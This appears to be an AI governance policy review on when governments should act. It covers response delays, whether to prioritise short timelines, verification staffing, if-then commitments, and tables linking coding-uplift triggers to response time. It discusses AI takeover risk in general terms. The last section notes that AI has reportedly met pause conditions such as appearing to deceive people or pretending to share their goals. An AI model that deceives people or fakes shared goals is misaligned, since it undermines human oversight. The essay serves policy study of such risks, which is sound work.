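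Diagnosis takes time, however, and RAND warns that the harm from waiting grows faster and faster. In a companion post, RAND says that a policy that works when the leader earns twice as much as the follower may fail when the leader earns five or ten times as much. RAND therefore wants governments to prepare several options in advance and be able to choose among them quickly. It doesn't recommend a particular policy. The advice also applies to negotiators, since both governments could use the same measures to judge how long a fair deal will remain available.

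### Should effort go to the shortest timelines?

People who expect AI to automate its own research soon often argue that everyone should plan for that case, because few others are preparing for it and the risk of an AI takeover is higher when events move fast. Forethought's note, which its two authors call rough, disputes that conclusion. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. These dates don't measure the length of the window, but Forethought expects later automation to bring a slower takeoff, and so more time to respond.

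A longer window would give people more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. Forethought thinks the community it writes for could keep growing by 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources two- to sixfold over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the surviving world is a good one. Very fast progress makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power, while a longer window makes it more likely that China or another authoritarian state leads.

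In a Forethought analysis, two researchers each estimated how valuable the future would be without an AI takeover. One rated futures with automation in 2035 as 29% more valuable than those with automation in 2027, and the other rated them 54% more valuable. By these figures, someone should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by roughly 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. It advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year. For problems other than takeover, such as coups, it tentatively favours focusing on 2045.

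The authors admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. They also leave out how likely each date is, which may matter more than anything they include. If someone could reduce the risk equally in both cases, even the higher estimate would favour 2027 if it were more than 1.54 times as likely as 2035. The note appeared in January 2026, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now put that ratio far above 1.54. Someone who shares Ege Erdil's median of 2040 could reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

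*The Scramble* estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and expects a crisis to increase that number a hundredfold or more. A workforce of 10,000 could do in about two days what 100 people do in six months. Today's specialists should therefore prepare now what a president would need in the first days of a crisis, and leave whatever can wait to the larger workforce.

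By this reasoning, advanced verification hardware can wait, whereas Marsh wants work on data-centre equipment to start now. Marsh has the better case for anything that needs long testing, since even 10,000 new engineers can't fit a year-long test into a week. *The Scramble* is more convincing about plans, draft terms and lists of chips. A small group can finish these now, and they lose most of their value if they arrive a month late.

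### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments could save time by deciding in advance what will make them act. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises that require a developer to have certain protections in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. A Carnegie follow-up (2024) reported that three leading companies had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by December 2024. The idea has wide support in principle. In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for companies to pause work jointly, 93% said that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

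Agreeing on what counts as sufficient is harder. Experts at a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought ordinary benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether AI can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes. Automation of research and development is the easiest to quantify, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies publish data on it.

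The right level for a trigger depends on how long the response takes. *AI Breakout Time* would set it by breakout time, so that a pause begins while inspectors can still catch a cheater. In Kokotajlo's August forecast, for example, coding uplift rises from 2 to about 20 by the time an Automated Coder arrives. To have their response in place by then, governments would have to start at these levels.

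| Time the response takes | Uplift at which it has to start |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 13.5 |
| 10 months | 5.8 |
| 20 months | 2.2 |
| 3 years | 1.1 |

On these figures, uplift would have passed 2.2 by October 2026, so a government that needs 20 months is already late. Work on a treaty that takes three years would have had to start when AI was barely helping engineers. If progress accelerates, every level in the table should be lower.

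The parties also have to agree on how to measure the number. A trigger set at 2.2 would already have been reached if they used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, but would look distant if they used the much smaller gain in METR's study of developers. A limit on training computation is much easier to check, but better algorithms make it less meaningful every year.

How certain a government should be before it acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If acting too late would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, it should act once the chance of real danger exceeds about 5%. But a trigger with a 10% chance of going off by mistake every three months has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in three years. After one needless halt, companies would lobby to weaken the rule, and officials might ignore the next warning.

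Governments can reduce the harm from false alarms by starting with a mild response. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which training a model above a computing threshold would trigger audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause only if the risks were unacceptable. A mistaken audit takes some of a company's time and money, so governments can set a low threshold for audits and require stronger evidence for a pause.

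Even a clear trigger may not lead to action. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes conditions for pausing AI development that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive people or pretends to share their goals. AI has since met or nearly met all of them, and nobody has paused development in response. People may explain away each warning once it arrives, or the conditions may have been so broad that a pause at the first sign of deception would have been a false alarm. Since nobody signed those commitments, the example can't show which explanation is right. A trigger would at least be harder to ignore if it were written into law and a named official had to act or publicly explain why not.
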